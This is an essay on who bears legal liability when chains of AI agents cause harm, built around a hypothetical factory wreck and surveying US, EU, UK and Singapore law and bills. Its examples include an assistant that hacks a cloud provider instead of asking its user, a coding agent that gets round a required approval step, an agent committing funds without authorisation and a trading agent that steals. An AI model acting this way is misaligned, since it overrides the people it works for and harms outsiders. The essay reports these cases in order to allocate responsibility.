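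In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), scalding water from a tank burned a worker at a coffee plant. A metalworking company had built the tank to the plant's specifications, without safety devices. New Jersey's highest court held that the company was not liable, because the tank posed no danger until others installed it in the larger system. Lab C could compare itself to the metalworking company, because its model could not change a safety hold until the operations team wrote the instructions and granted write access. The defence would be weaker if lab C's engineers had helped design the operations agent. AI labs that send staff to build agents with their customers therefore take on more legal risk than labs that only publish a model.

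The rule protects vendor B much less. Its agent's only job was to find the right record, and the agent failed at that before anyone combined it with anything else.

In older cases, an identifiable company assembled the parts. If vendor A's orchestrating agent finds vendor B in a public directory during the job, software assembles the system, which may exist for only a few seconds. The manufacturer might count as the assembler because it turned the agents on and allowed outside connections. But American product liability applies to those who sell or distribute products, and the manufacturer sold the system to nobody, so the victims would have to prove negligence.

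Vendor A looks like the better candidate. Its product is meant to choose sub-agents, so choosing them badly is a flaw in its own design, just as a pharmacy robot that picks the wrong bottle is badly designed even though another company made the pills. A claimant could propose an alternative design that uses only vetted sources for safety-related tasks. If vendor B would have passed the vetting, the claimant could instead propose a design that requires a second source.

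### When a business loses only money

Under the economic-loss rule, a business that can prove a product was defective still usually cannot recover purely financial loss in tort, such as lost profits or the cost of replacing the product. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered four oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' faulty turbines for repair costs and lost income. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the turbines had damaged only themselves. The court was applying maritime law, but most states have a similar rule. The reasoning is that businesses can bargain over price and warranties, so a court should not improve the terms for a buyer that accepted weaker ones at a lower price.

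This matters a great deal for agents inside firms because much of the harm they can do is financial. They can pay the wrong supplier, order ten times too much steel or miss a filing date. If the operations agent had wrongly kept the line stopped for a week, costing the manufacturer $10 million in sales, the manufacturer could seek compensation only under its contracts with the vendors.

A wrecked production line is different, because the defective software has damaged other property. In *Saratoga Fishing v. J.M. Martinac* (1997), the Supreme Court held that equipment added by a ship's first owner was other property, so a later owner could sue in tort for its loss when the ship sank. On that reasoning, the manufacturer could sue vendor B in tort for the damage to the line. Some states are stricter with commercial buyers. In 1992, Michigan's highest court limited dairy farmers to contract remedies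 after a faulty milking system harmed their cows, reasoning that buyers of such a system should bargain over that risk. A vendor could argue that buyers of a maintenance agent should likewise bargain over the risk of damage to production machinery.

The customers with damaged goods have a stronger claim, because their loss is physical and they never had a chance to bargain with the vendors. A customer whose goods were untouched, but who lost sales because the factory delivered late, would normally recover nothing in tort. The rule does not affect the injured worker's claim for bodily harm.

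### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. It treats the developer as a manufacturer, and a claimant need not prove fault. Information alone is not a product, so the directive would cover the agent that selected vendor B's wrong record but not the record itself.

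The new rules apply to products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive still governs older products. If vendor A put its orchestrating agent on the market in October 2026, the old rules apply until an update or its own continuous learning substantially modifies the agent.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, so claimants don't have to propose a better design. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning, and the foreseeable effects of other products that people will connect to it. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

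Victims can claim against several companies:

- The maker of the product is liable, including for a defective component that it built in or agreed to.
- The maker of that component is liable too, unless the defect is due to the design of the larger product or to instructions from its maker.
- If a maker is outside the EU, the importer and the maker's authorised representative are also liable. If there is neither, a company that handles storage and dispatch can be.
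- A distributor is liable if nobody can identify one of these companies in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

Anyone who develops a product for their own use also counts as its manufacturer. The factory's owner would therefore answer for the operations agent as its manufacturer, even though it never sold the agent. Victims whom the directive protects could then recover damages in many of the cases where a careful deployer would escape liability under negligence law.

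When several companies are liable for the same harm, the European Union's directive makes them jointly and severally liable, and none of them can limit by contract what it owes the victim. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the claim either. Vendor B would owe an injured worker the same amount even if it proved that the manufacturer had switched off approvals.

The rules on evidence address the complaint that makers hold all the documents. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement, such as keeping logs. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show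 that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and need not explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut each presumption. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product.

The directive also comes close to covering chains that form during a job. The maker of a product answers for a connected component only if it authorised or consented to the connection, and merely making a connection technically possible is not consent. Vendor A would answer for vendor B's agent if it presented that agent as part of its own service, but probably not if its orchestrating agent could call anything in a public directory. In the second case, the victim would have to claim against vendor B directly or show that the orchestrating agent was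 unsafe because it relied on unknown agents.

For harm inside firms, the directive's main weakness is that only natural persons can claim, which excludes companies. It also gives no compensation for property used exclusively for professional purposes, lost business data or purely financial loss. The manufacturer in the first version of the factory case therefore gets nothing from the directive and has to rely on its contracts and national law, as do most of the customers in the second version. A private person whose vintage motorcycle was damaged beside the line could claim, and so could an insurer that had already paid that person.

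The injured worker gains most, because they can claim against vendor B and any other maker of a defective agent for medical costs, lost income and, where national law allows it, pain and suffering. It is less clear whether they can also sue their employer as the maker of the operations agent. Some countries restrict such claims, as Germany does through its statutory accident insurance. The directive forbids national law to limit a maker's liability but does not affect social security schemes, so courts may have to decide which rule prevails.

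### Who is the maker of a fine-tuned model?

Open-weight models weaken part of the case for holding makers responsible. Lab C gives its model away, so it cannot spread the cost of accidents through the price. It may earn money in other ways, such as hosting the model for customers who don't want to run it themselves. But a university that publishes a model has no such income, and it might not publish if it faced unlimited liability.

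The European Union's directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the software's publisher, answers for its defects. Lab C might not qualify for the exemption, because a free product can still be part of a commercial activity. A court could well decide that the model is part of one if lab C released the weights to attract customers to its paid hosting. The directive also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may freely use, change and pass on. Many developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters but withhold the training data and code, or restrict what users may do, so their models may not fit that description.

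Suppose the operations team fine-tuned lab C's model, training it further on 5,000 of the firm's old maintenance tickets. Many of the tickets recorded hurried restarts, and the model became quicker to clear holds. Under the directive, a company becomes the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. Where product-safety rules have no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard or alters or increases an existing one.

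The hurried tickets clearly increased the hazard. Whether lab C foresaw the change depends on its risk assessment. Any lab that publishes weights expects people to fine-tune them, and if the assessment covered industrial maintenance, the modification might not be substantial. Oddly, a thorough risk assessment could therefore make it harder for lab C to pass responsibility on. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for the AI Act set a much simpler test for general-purpose models. As a rough guide, a firm that modifies one becomes a model provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. Hardly any in-house fine-tuning comes close, but the guidelines concern regulatory duties and do not settle who pays compensation.

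A firm that has substantially modified a product can still avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it did not affect. This rule makes sense for a van with new seats, but it is hard to point to an unaffected part of a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning may shift parameters throughout the model or add new ones that influence every answer. Lab C can argue that the defect arose after release. A lab that hosts its own model would often lose this argument, because makers remain liable for later defects in software under their control. Lab C has a stronger case because it cannot update a copy running on the factory's computers.

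Anyone can download the original model, so engineers could compare it with the fine-tuned version by giving each the same task a thousand times. If the original clears the hold in 5 runs and the fine-tuned version in 300, the operations team's training is the main cause. If both clear it in about 300, the team has good evidence that its training was not to blame, although its instructions and permissions might still be.

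American common law might treat no one as the maker in such a case. Strict product liability traditionally requires that a product reach the user without substantial change, so lab C would argue that fine-tuning had made such a change. The manufacturer would argue that it never sold the agent. The customers could still sue the manufacturer for negligence. The injured worker usually could not, since most states do not let workers sue an employer that makes its own equipment as if it were an outside manufacturer.

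### Four American proposals

Makers' liability has support across much of American politics. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that nothing would do more for safety than making AI's creators liable for their products (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The administration prefers existing liability law to new rules, but legislators and campaigners have proposed changing that law. Their proposals differ a good deal in who would pay and for what.

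The Durbin–Hawley AI LEAD Act is the broadest bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty, and unreasonably dangerous or defective products. For design claims, the claimant would still have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. But according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill replaces "manufacturing" in traditional defect law with "development or process used to produce". That might make developers strictly liable for flawed training, as Herbosch wants.

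Under this bill, a deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, a court must dismiss the deployer if the developer is solvent and before the court. If the developer is bankrupt or out of reach, the deployer can be held liable in its place and may then seek repayment. So if the factory's owner had only bought agents, the customers would recover from vendor B, and from the owner only if vendor B could not pay. But the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who designs or substantially modifies a system for their own commercial use, so the owner would be a developer of the operations agent whether or not the agent was fine-tuned.

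The U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* would also make contract terms between developers and deployers unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability, which could help the manufacturer when it suffers the loss itself. It is less clear that a company could sue under the bill. One section heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but according to the committee's summary, only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general could sue.

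Hawley's newer bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is about hacking. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and legal experts quoted by Eastland and Stanciuc warn that intent is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) says the bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Stanciuc instead describes liability for developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds closer to negligence. Recklessness is much harder to prove, since it usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Neither version would cover the factory case, because no agent there broke into anything.

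Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to pursue claims against AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The Act departs further from negligence than any other proposal before Congress. It might help the customers and the worker, who are not parties to the vendors' contracts, more than it helps the manufacturer.

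The Future of Life Institute would also drop the requirement to prove fault, but only for catastrophes. Its model bill covers events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or destroy at least $1 billion of property. Only developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would be liable, and deployers would be exempt. The factory's $10 million loss is 1% of the property threshold, but the threshold can also apply to harm over any twelve months, so a hundred similar wrecks in a year might reach it. A lab that publishes weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions of its model, however much a firm had fine-tuned it.

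| Proposal | Who answers | Standard | Would it cover the factory? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that modify, misuse or stand in | Mixed: design and warning defects, broken warranties, some strict liability | Probably, at least for the worker | Introduced September 2025, in committee in mid-2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and users of agents | Recklessness or failure to set reasonable limits, depending on the report | No, because it concerns hacking | Announced September 2026, reports conflict on introduction |
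| CLAIM Act | Developers | Liability despite reasonable care | Possibly, for outsiders | Draft released October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Developers of the largest models | Strict liability for catastrophes | No, the loss is too small | Model text published July 2026 |

None of the four is law. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists that bill at the committee stage. Reports from 1 October differ on whether the Hawley–Murphy bill had been introduced. Roll Call wrote that Hawley had announced plans to introduce it, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had already done so.

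### Useful technology and unforeseen uses

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that American courts will hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if the courts consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to prove that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, he told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Negligence is hard to prove while standards of reasonable care for AI are still forming.

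Calo's argument is well supported for one form of strict liability, the rule for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Courts have traditionally weighed an activity's value to the community before applying that rule, and a parts-records agent is far less dangerous than blasting. Usefulness is a weaker defense in product liability. Makers of useful products such as cars and ladders are still strictly liable for manufacturing defects. In a design claim, a court weighs the product's benefits against its risks, so usefulness can help defend a good design but does not excuse an easily avoidable flaw. Vendor B could hardly justify the lack of a machine-number check by showing how much time its agent saves.

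A legislature can also settle the matter by statute. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged senators to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call. Herbosch is more cautious, because some benefits of improving AI go to people who neither develop nor use it, and heavy early liability could stop products that would later become safer than the alternatives. Herbosch concludes that society should sometimes bear part of the risk. That argument might justify public support for self-driving cars, which could save many strangers' lives. It is less persuasive for an agent that saves a factory some planning time, since most of the gain goes to the firms that sell or use it.

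If victims do have to prove a defect or negligence, they may not need to look inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court can infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. The AI LEAD Act would allow a similar inference for harm of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, according to the National Law Review. Returning the wrong machine's record is about as obvious a failure as running a red light. Fault is less obvious when an agent clears a hold after receiving a false but plausible record, because a careful human might have done the same.

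Makers can be answerable even if, as they also object, they cannot foresee each use of a general tool, because they only have to foresee the type of harm. A company that sells parts records to factories can expect someone to rely on them when deciding whether a machine is safe to start. Vendor A can likewise expect its orchestrating agent to receive bad information from some of the services it calls.

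For lab C the objection is much stronger. People use its model for homework, translation and many other things, and the lab had no say in connecting it to a safety lock. It can test for general weaknesses, such as acting on unverified data, and tell users what it found, but it cannot design a maintenance procedure for a factory it knows nothing about. But if lab C had advertised the model as ready to run industrial equipment unsupervised, it could not call that use unforeseeable.

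## The view that everyone in the chain should answer according to control

Vendor B and the manufacturer could each have prevented the wreck, but neither could have taken the other's precaution. Some lawyers and regulators conclude that each party should answer for the part it controlled, and that courts should divide the loss accordingly.

Their best argument is that any rule that holds only one party liable excuses others who could easily have helped prevent the harm. If only the manufacturer pays, vendor B can go on accepting requests without a machine number for as long as factories keep buying, and if only vendor B pays, the manufacturer can switch off approvals for every hold in the building. In ordinary accidents, courts already have another option. When a driver speeds and a garage has botched the brakes, a court can hold both liable and divide the damages between them. Yao (2026),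 in *Acting with AI*, complains that people debating AI tend to blame either the user or the maker, although tort law has long had ways of sharing a loss among several parties.

### An assistant that hacks a cloud provider

Between March and May 2026, IMDA's working group in Singapore tried this approach on a detailed case. The group had more than twenty members, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but its membership list includes no consumer organisation. It considered only private law, mainly Singapore's, and made no policy recommendations. Most members thought that contract and negligence law could handle many cases, although victims would struggle with the cost and complexity of proving their claims.

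In the group's hypothetical, Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y, which operates a browser by clicking and typing as a person would. She gives the agent a link to a document containing her phone number and credit-card details, hosted by a cloud provider, Z. She also tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. She then asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The hack causes more downtime and makes other people's documents public, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves.

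The group then asked what each party had controlled and what reasonable care might have required of it.

| Party | What it controlled | What care might have required | What the group left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, limits on output | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclosing known gaps | How much it must do about uses it cannot see |
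| Tool provider | The software that clicks and types | Perhaps blocking sites known to be harmful | Whether a tool that worked correctly needed extra safeguards |
| Company Y | The agent's instructions, tools and approval features | Testing for unsafe behaviour, giving users a means of oversight, disclosing risks | Whether its disclaimer limited its duty |
| Alice | Her request and her monitoring of the agent | Telling the agent to ask first, as she did | Whether an ordinary user must keep watching |
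| Cloud provider Z | The security of its servers | Industry-standard protection, which it had | Whether it must guard against agents in particular |
| People whose data leaked | Where they kept their documents | Nothing | None |

Nobody in the table is obviously to blame. The agent's written reasoning shows that it rated the hack as high-impact and would normally have consulted Alice, but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up. A stronger instruction from Alice probably wouldn't have helped, then, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect why it acted.

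Members disagreed about how far a duty of care should reach. Company Y may have been best placed to restrain the agent, but a duty to Z and to the strangers whose files Z stored would come close to a duty to the whole world. One possible reply was that companies that sell agents at scale and keep patching them ought to have such strangers in mind. The factory case is easier because vendor B sells records to factories, and the people who work or store goods near a machine are a small and obvious group.

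The group also disagreed about what model developers should be responsible for. Some members would expect a developer to deal only with general risks, such as invented facts, data leaks and malicious prompts, because it cannot anticipate every use. Others replied that the developer has the most control over the model's basic behaviour, so it should build in strong safeguards and warn everyone downstream about the remaining weaknesses. The two positions have similar results in the factory case, since under both lab C should test for general weaknesses and publish the results.

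### What each party has to foresee

Foreseeability matters in a chain because each party can say that it never imagined what the other parties' agents would do. That excuse works if no harm was foreseeable, because the party then owes no duty of care. It usually fails if only the manner of the harm was unexpected. In an example from IMDA, a company's trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that a trading agent might lose people money, so it can still be liable.

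One member described a coding agent that had fixed a bug and needed approval to release the fix from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way round the approval step. Anyone could predict that unapproved code might break something, even if few people would have predicted the workaround. It is harder to judge whether the break-in at Z was foreseeable. Members thought hacking was arguably an abnormal escalation for an assistant that books classes, in which case the damage might be too remote for anyone to owe compensation.

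Some members answered that everybody now knows agents behave unpredictably, so whoever builds or uses one has accepted the risk of harms they didn't specifically foresee. That goes too far if it covers every type of harm, since it would make each party answerable for anything at all. The argument seems right when limited to types of harm that agents are already known to cause. For example, each published case of an agent breaking into a computer system makes it harder for the next defendant to call a break-in unforeseeable.

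English lawyers have said more about who would be liable. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding legal statement on harms that nobody caused deliberately. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, it concludes that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable in negligence for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. On that reasoning, the customers would have good claims against the manufacturer and vendor B, but a poor one against lab C.

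Negligence matters more in England than in the European Union, because English product liability law probably does not cover software sold on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this.

The taskforce also ties liability to autonomy. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely a court is to hold its developer liable for what it does autonomously. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy on the same principle, and would place most liability on the user at the lowest level and on developers and providers at the highest. But a user can also give a system its autonomy. The operations agent cleared the hold without approval because the manufacturer had switched off the approval requirement, and it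 would be odd for that choice to shift the loss to vendor A or lab C.

Causation can be hard to prove when several parties were careless. Suppose the operations agent clears a hold whenever two of three parts databases list a part as new, and all three return the wrong record because the companies running them were careless. Each company can truthfully say that the agent would have cleared the hold without its mistake, because the other two databases also listed the part as new. No single mistake was enough to clear the hold either. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) explains that the taskforce's final statement points to an existing rule in English law for cases where several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm. Under that rule, a claimant may only have to show that a party "materially contributed to the damage". The taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts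 could not apply it to AI.

The injured worker would be better off in England than in most of the United States. The taskforce, like DeMott, reasons that software is not a person, so an employer cannot be vicariously liable for it. But an English employer must provide a safe system of work and cannot pass that duty to anyone else. Mishcon de Reya reports that such an employer is likely to be liable for harm by AI even if it used the AI carefully. The employer could then seek a contribution from a party that was at fault, such as the developer, according to Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

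### Duties set in advance: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties in advance, while negligence law divides responsibility after an accident. The Act's duties fall mainly on the deployer and the provider. The provider develops a system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs. The European Commission says the Act's definitions are broad enough to cover AI agents.

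Vendors A and B would be providers of their agents. The manufacturer would be the deployer of vendor A's agent and the provider of its own operations agent. Whether the operations agent is high-risk would depend mainly on whether it counts as a safety component and on which product-safety rules apply to the line.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates:

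- Rules for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026.
- Rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027.
- Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

Lab C may therefore already have duties that a regulator can enforce, while the vendors and the manufacturer have a year or more to prepare. According to Solicitors Journal, the maximum fine for a general-purpose model provider is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

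Under the Act's rules on the value chain, set out in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the manufacturer had bought an office planning agent and put it in charge of safety locks, it might have taken on the provider's duties. The original vendor would then have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the product terms could therefore leave the manufacturer with the duties but without the vendor's information.

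The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each supplier of its components about the information and help the provider needs. Publishers of most free and open-source components are exempt, but publishers of general-purpose models are not. Lab C would apparently need such an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on its model, although it may not know who has downloaded the weights.

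The written agreement is even harder to arrange when an orchestrating agent picks its sub-agents during the job, because no one can sign terms with a supplier that hasn't been chosen. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles allow for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. It advises providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. Nobody could complete that inventory for an agent that can call anything in a public directory.

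The Act does not say how the companies should divide a victim's loss. Courts do that under national rules on apportionment.

### Dividing the $10 million

Suppose the customers lose goods worth $10 million, and a court puts 50% of the fault on the manufacturer, 30% on vendor A and 20% on vendor B. Vendor A's share might be this large if it had recommended vendor B's agent without testing it. If vendor B is insolvent and pays nothing, who bears its $2 million share depends on the rule for unpaid shares.

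| Rule | Customers recover | Manufacturer bears | Vendor A bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $8 million | $5 million | $3 million |
| Joint and several, customers collect from the manufacturer, which absorbs the missing share | $10 million | $7 million | $3 million |
| Joint and several, customers collect from vendor A, which absorbs the missing share | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
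| Joint and several, missing share spread in proportion to fault | $10 million | $6.25 million | $3.75 million |

Under the last rule, each solvent party bears a fraction of the loss equal to its own share of fault divided by the solvent parties' combined share. The manufacturer bears 0.5 ÷ 0.8 of the $10 million loss, or $6.25 million, and vendor A bears 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or $3.75 million.

Having each company pay only its own share fits the idea that companies should answer for what they controlled, since vendor A had no say in vendor B's finances. But it leaves $2 million of the loss with the customers, who controlled nothing. Joint and several liability is fairer to them, but it makes one company pay for another's fault. If vendor A failed too, the manufacturer would pay the full $10 million despite being only half at fault. If a court found lab C even 1% at fault, lab C could be exposed to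 the whole claim, so a company with a small role and a large bank balance would fight any finding of fault.

Some American states compromise by making only the main wrongdoer jointly liable. In Texas, a defendant generally has to be more than 50% responsible for this to apply. At exactly 50%, the manufacturer would pay $5 million. At 51%, with vendor B's share reduced to 19%, the customers could collect everything from the manufacturer, which would bear $7 million after vendor A repaid its $3 million share. That percentage point would cost the manufacturer $2 million, and evidence about an agent's behaviour is unlikely to be that precise.

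Control could also determine who absorbs the missing share. If the manufacturer chose vendor B, it could have checked vendor B's accounts or asked for proof of insurance, so it has weak grounds for objecting to bearing the $2 million. If vendor A's orchestrating agent made the choice on its own, vendor A was better placed to insist on insured suppliers. Spreading the share in proportion to fault would spare the court from deciding who controlled the choice, but it would ignore that control. Contracts between the companies may shift the final cost again after the court decides.

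### Finding the step that went wrong

Percentages like these need a method, and Yao offers one based on how far an agent departed from the task that a person authorised. It borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when their plans fit together, they respond to each other, and they all know this. Yao uses the theory to locate the point at which the agent's actions departed from the user's plan, without claiming that software can share a plan in Bratman's full sense.

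Yao separates three kinds of interaction. If a person directs every step, the AI is a mere tool, and ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. In joint planning, one side sets the direction and the other works out or carries out the details. Usually the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, but the roles can be reversed, as when a lawyer files a brief based on an AI's research. In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the goal with one that nobody approved.

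A court would classify the harmful step by using the agent's log to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Did the step fall within the agent's permissions? Did the agent do something irreversible, legally significant or likely to affect outsiders without asking for confirmation?

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao does not class this as drift, because the sponsorship was a means to the man's goal. But the man never approved such a commitment, and Yao would consider holding liable whoever let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step. The man would share the blame if he had knowingly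 given the agent general authority to pay.

In the factory case, the production manager set the goal of restarting the line, and the agent cleared the hold to meet it. The step was within the agent's permissions, but it put other people's property at risk and the agent did not ask first. This is joint planning with a missing confirmation step, so responsibility falls largely on the manufacturer's operations team, which gave the agent that much freedom. Vendor B would be answerable too if it presented the record as certain, because Yao requires systems to disclose their sources and their degree of confidence. Yao expects evidence from multi-agent chains to be more complicated, and would count missing logs against whichever company controlled the logging.

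Yao's treatment of drift is less convincing. Yao compares drift to an employee's frolic, so the user's vicarious liability disappears and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design. DeMott's objection applies, since a malfunctioning program is the user's failed equipment rather than an employee pursuing personal ends. The comparison could also benefit a firm whose agent strays furthest from its task. Yao limits this problem by letting courts reduce the protection of a user who knowingly relaxed the controls, but they would need to do so often.

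Srinivasan suggests a simpler starting point for chains that no person assembled. Legislators could presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves that the responsibility lay elsewhere. This rebuttable presumption is one of three options, alongside joint and several liability and proportional fault. The customers could start with vendor A and leave it to explain what the other agents did. This makes most sense if vendor A's agent selected the others, because vendor A designed the selection process. In the original factory case, the manufacturer built the operations agent and chose to connect it, so vendor A ought to be able to rebut the presumption. A legislature would have to define what counts as rebuttal, or the parties would still argue over causation at that stage.

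Tomašev and colleagues want to settle responsibility before harm occurs. They start from a chain of contracts in which each party answers to the one above it for everything its subcontractors do. But in a long chain, no user can realistically audit the agents several steps away. So they propose "liability firebreaks", agreed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks.

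The decision to lift the safety hold would be a natural place for a firebreak. Vendor B could guarantee its record, and would then owe the manufacturer $10 million when the record proved false. If it declined, the operations agent would have to stop and ask the production manager. Software cannot owe money, so vendor B would have to authorise the guarantee in advance, probably up to a limit and for a higher fee. A vendor that charges a very high fee for the guarantee presumably doubts its records.

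A guarantee from an insolvent vendor is worthless, so a firebreak needs insurance or a deposit behind it. Asking a person also has limits, because, as Tomašev and colleagues warn, people who receive too many requests start approving them without thought. A firebreak is a contract, so it cannot take away the customers' right to sue the manufacturer, though it could fund what the manufacturer owes them.

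### When everyone took reasonable care

Now suppose the manufacturer had required two independent records and a trained person's approval before lifting any hold. Vendor B had tested its agent thoroughly and disclosed a tiny error rate, vendor A had vetted vendor B, and lab C had published its model's known weaknesses. By a rare coincidence, both records are wrong in the same way, and the approver has no reason to doubt them. The line starts and wrecks the customers' goods.

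The customers recover nothing under negligence law. Each party's share of liability is its fault divided by everyone's total fault, and here both are zero. The type of harm was foreseeable, but negligence law requires only reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and every party took them. The Singapore group accepted that Alice's case might be like this.

In some cases where everyone seems to have taken reasonable care, a closer look would show that someone had not. Reasonable care applies to the decision to use an agent at all, and IMDA notes that a deployer can fall short by choosing the wrong use. If a technician could have opened a panel and checked the part in five minutes, a court might well find that the manufacturer should have sent one. But inspection is sometimes expensive or impossible, and some accidents will still be nobody's fault however strictly courts define care.

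For that remainder, somebody has to bear the loss regardless of fault. The Singapore group considered making the model developer, the system builder and the deployer jointly and strictly liable. A victim could claim against any of them, and the companies would then divide the cost according to their degree of control. Supporters said this would compensate victims quickly and encourage tighter limits on what agents may do. Opponents feared open-ended liability and objected that careful companies would pay the same as careless ones. Others replied that careful companies had still chosen to release or use something they knew was unpredictable.

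Each of the group's compromises would leave different people uncompensated. The group mentioned limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to dealings with consumers, but restricting it to consumer dealings would exclude most of the manufacturer's customers. A cap on the amount would make liability easier to insure. But if only the manufacturer were strictly liable, with a cap of $4 million, the customers would still lose $6 million.

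Another compromise would limit liability to parties one or two "hops" from the harm. The group did not define a hop. If hops are supply relationships counted outwards from the customers, the manufacturer is one hop away, vendor B is two, and a company that sold vendor B false data is three and would not be liable. Such a limit protects distant firms from claims they could never have priced, but it applies regardless of who controlled the fault. It would also give vendors a reason to buy risky components through intermediaries.

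The most practical compromise is to name one party that pays the victim first and then recovers from the others. Interface explains that Britain already does something similar for self-driving cars, where the insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then pursue whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer or software developer. In the factory, the manufacturer's insurer could pay the customers $10 million. But if every party was careful, the insurer could pursue nobody for negligence and would bear the whole loss, unless the law also set shares that do not depend on fault.

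IMDA suggests asking whether each party's share of the risk matches its share of the benefits. Suppose the chain is worth $1 million a year, of which the manufacturer keeps $900,000 in savings, vendor A earns $80,000 and vendor B earns $20,000. Splitting the $10 million loss in proportion to benefit would put $9 million on the manufacturer, $800,000 on vendor A and $200,000 on vendor B. Splitting it by control might put much more on vendor B, whose agent supplied one of the false records. Benefit is easier to measure than control, and small vendors could more easily insure against their shares, but vendor B would have little reason to make an already carefully built product safer.

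## The view that named people inside the firm should answer

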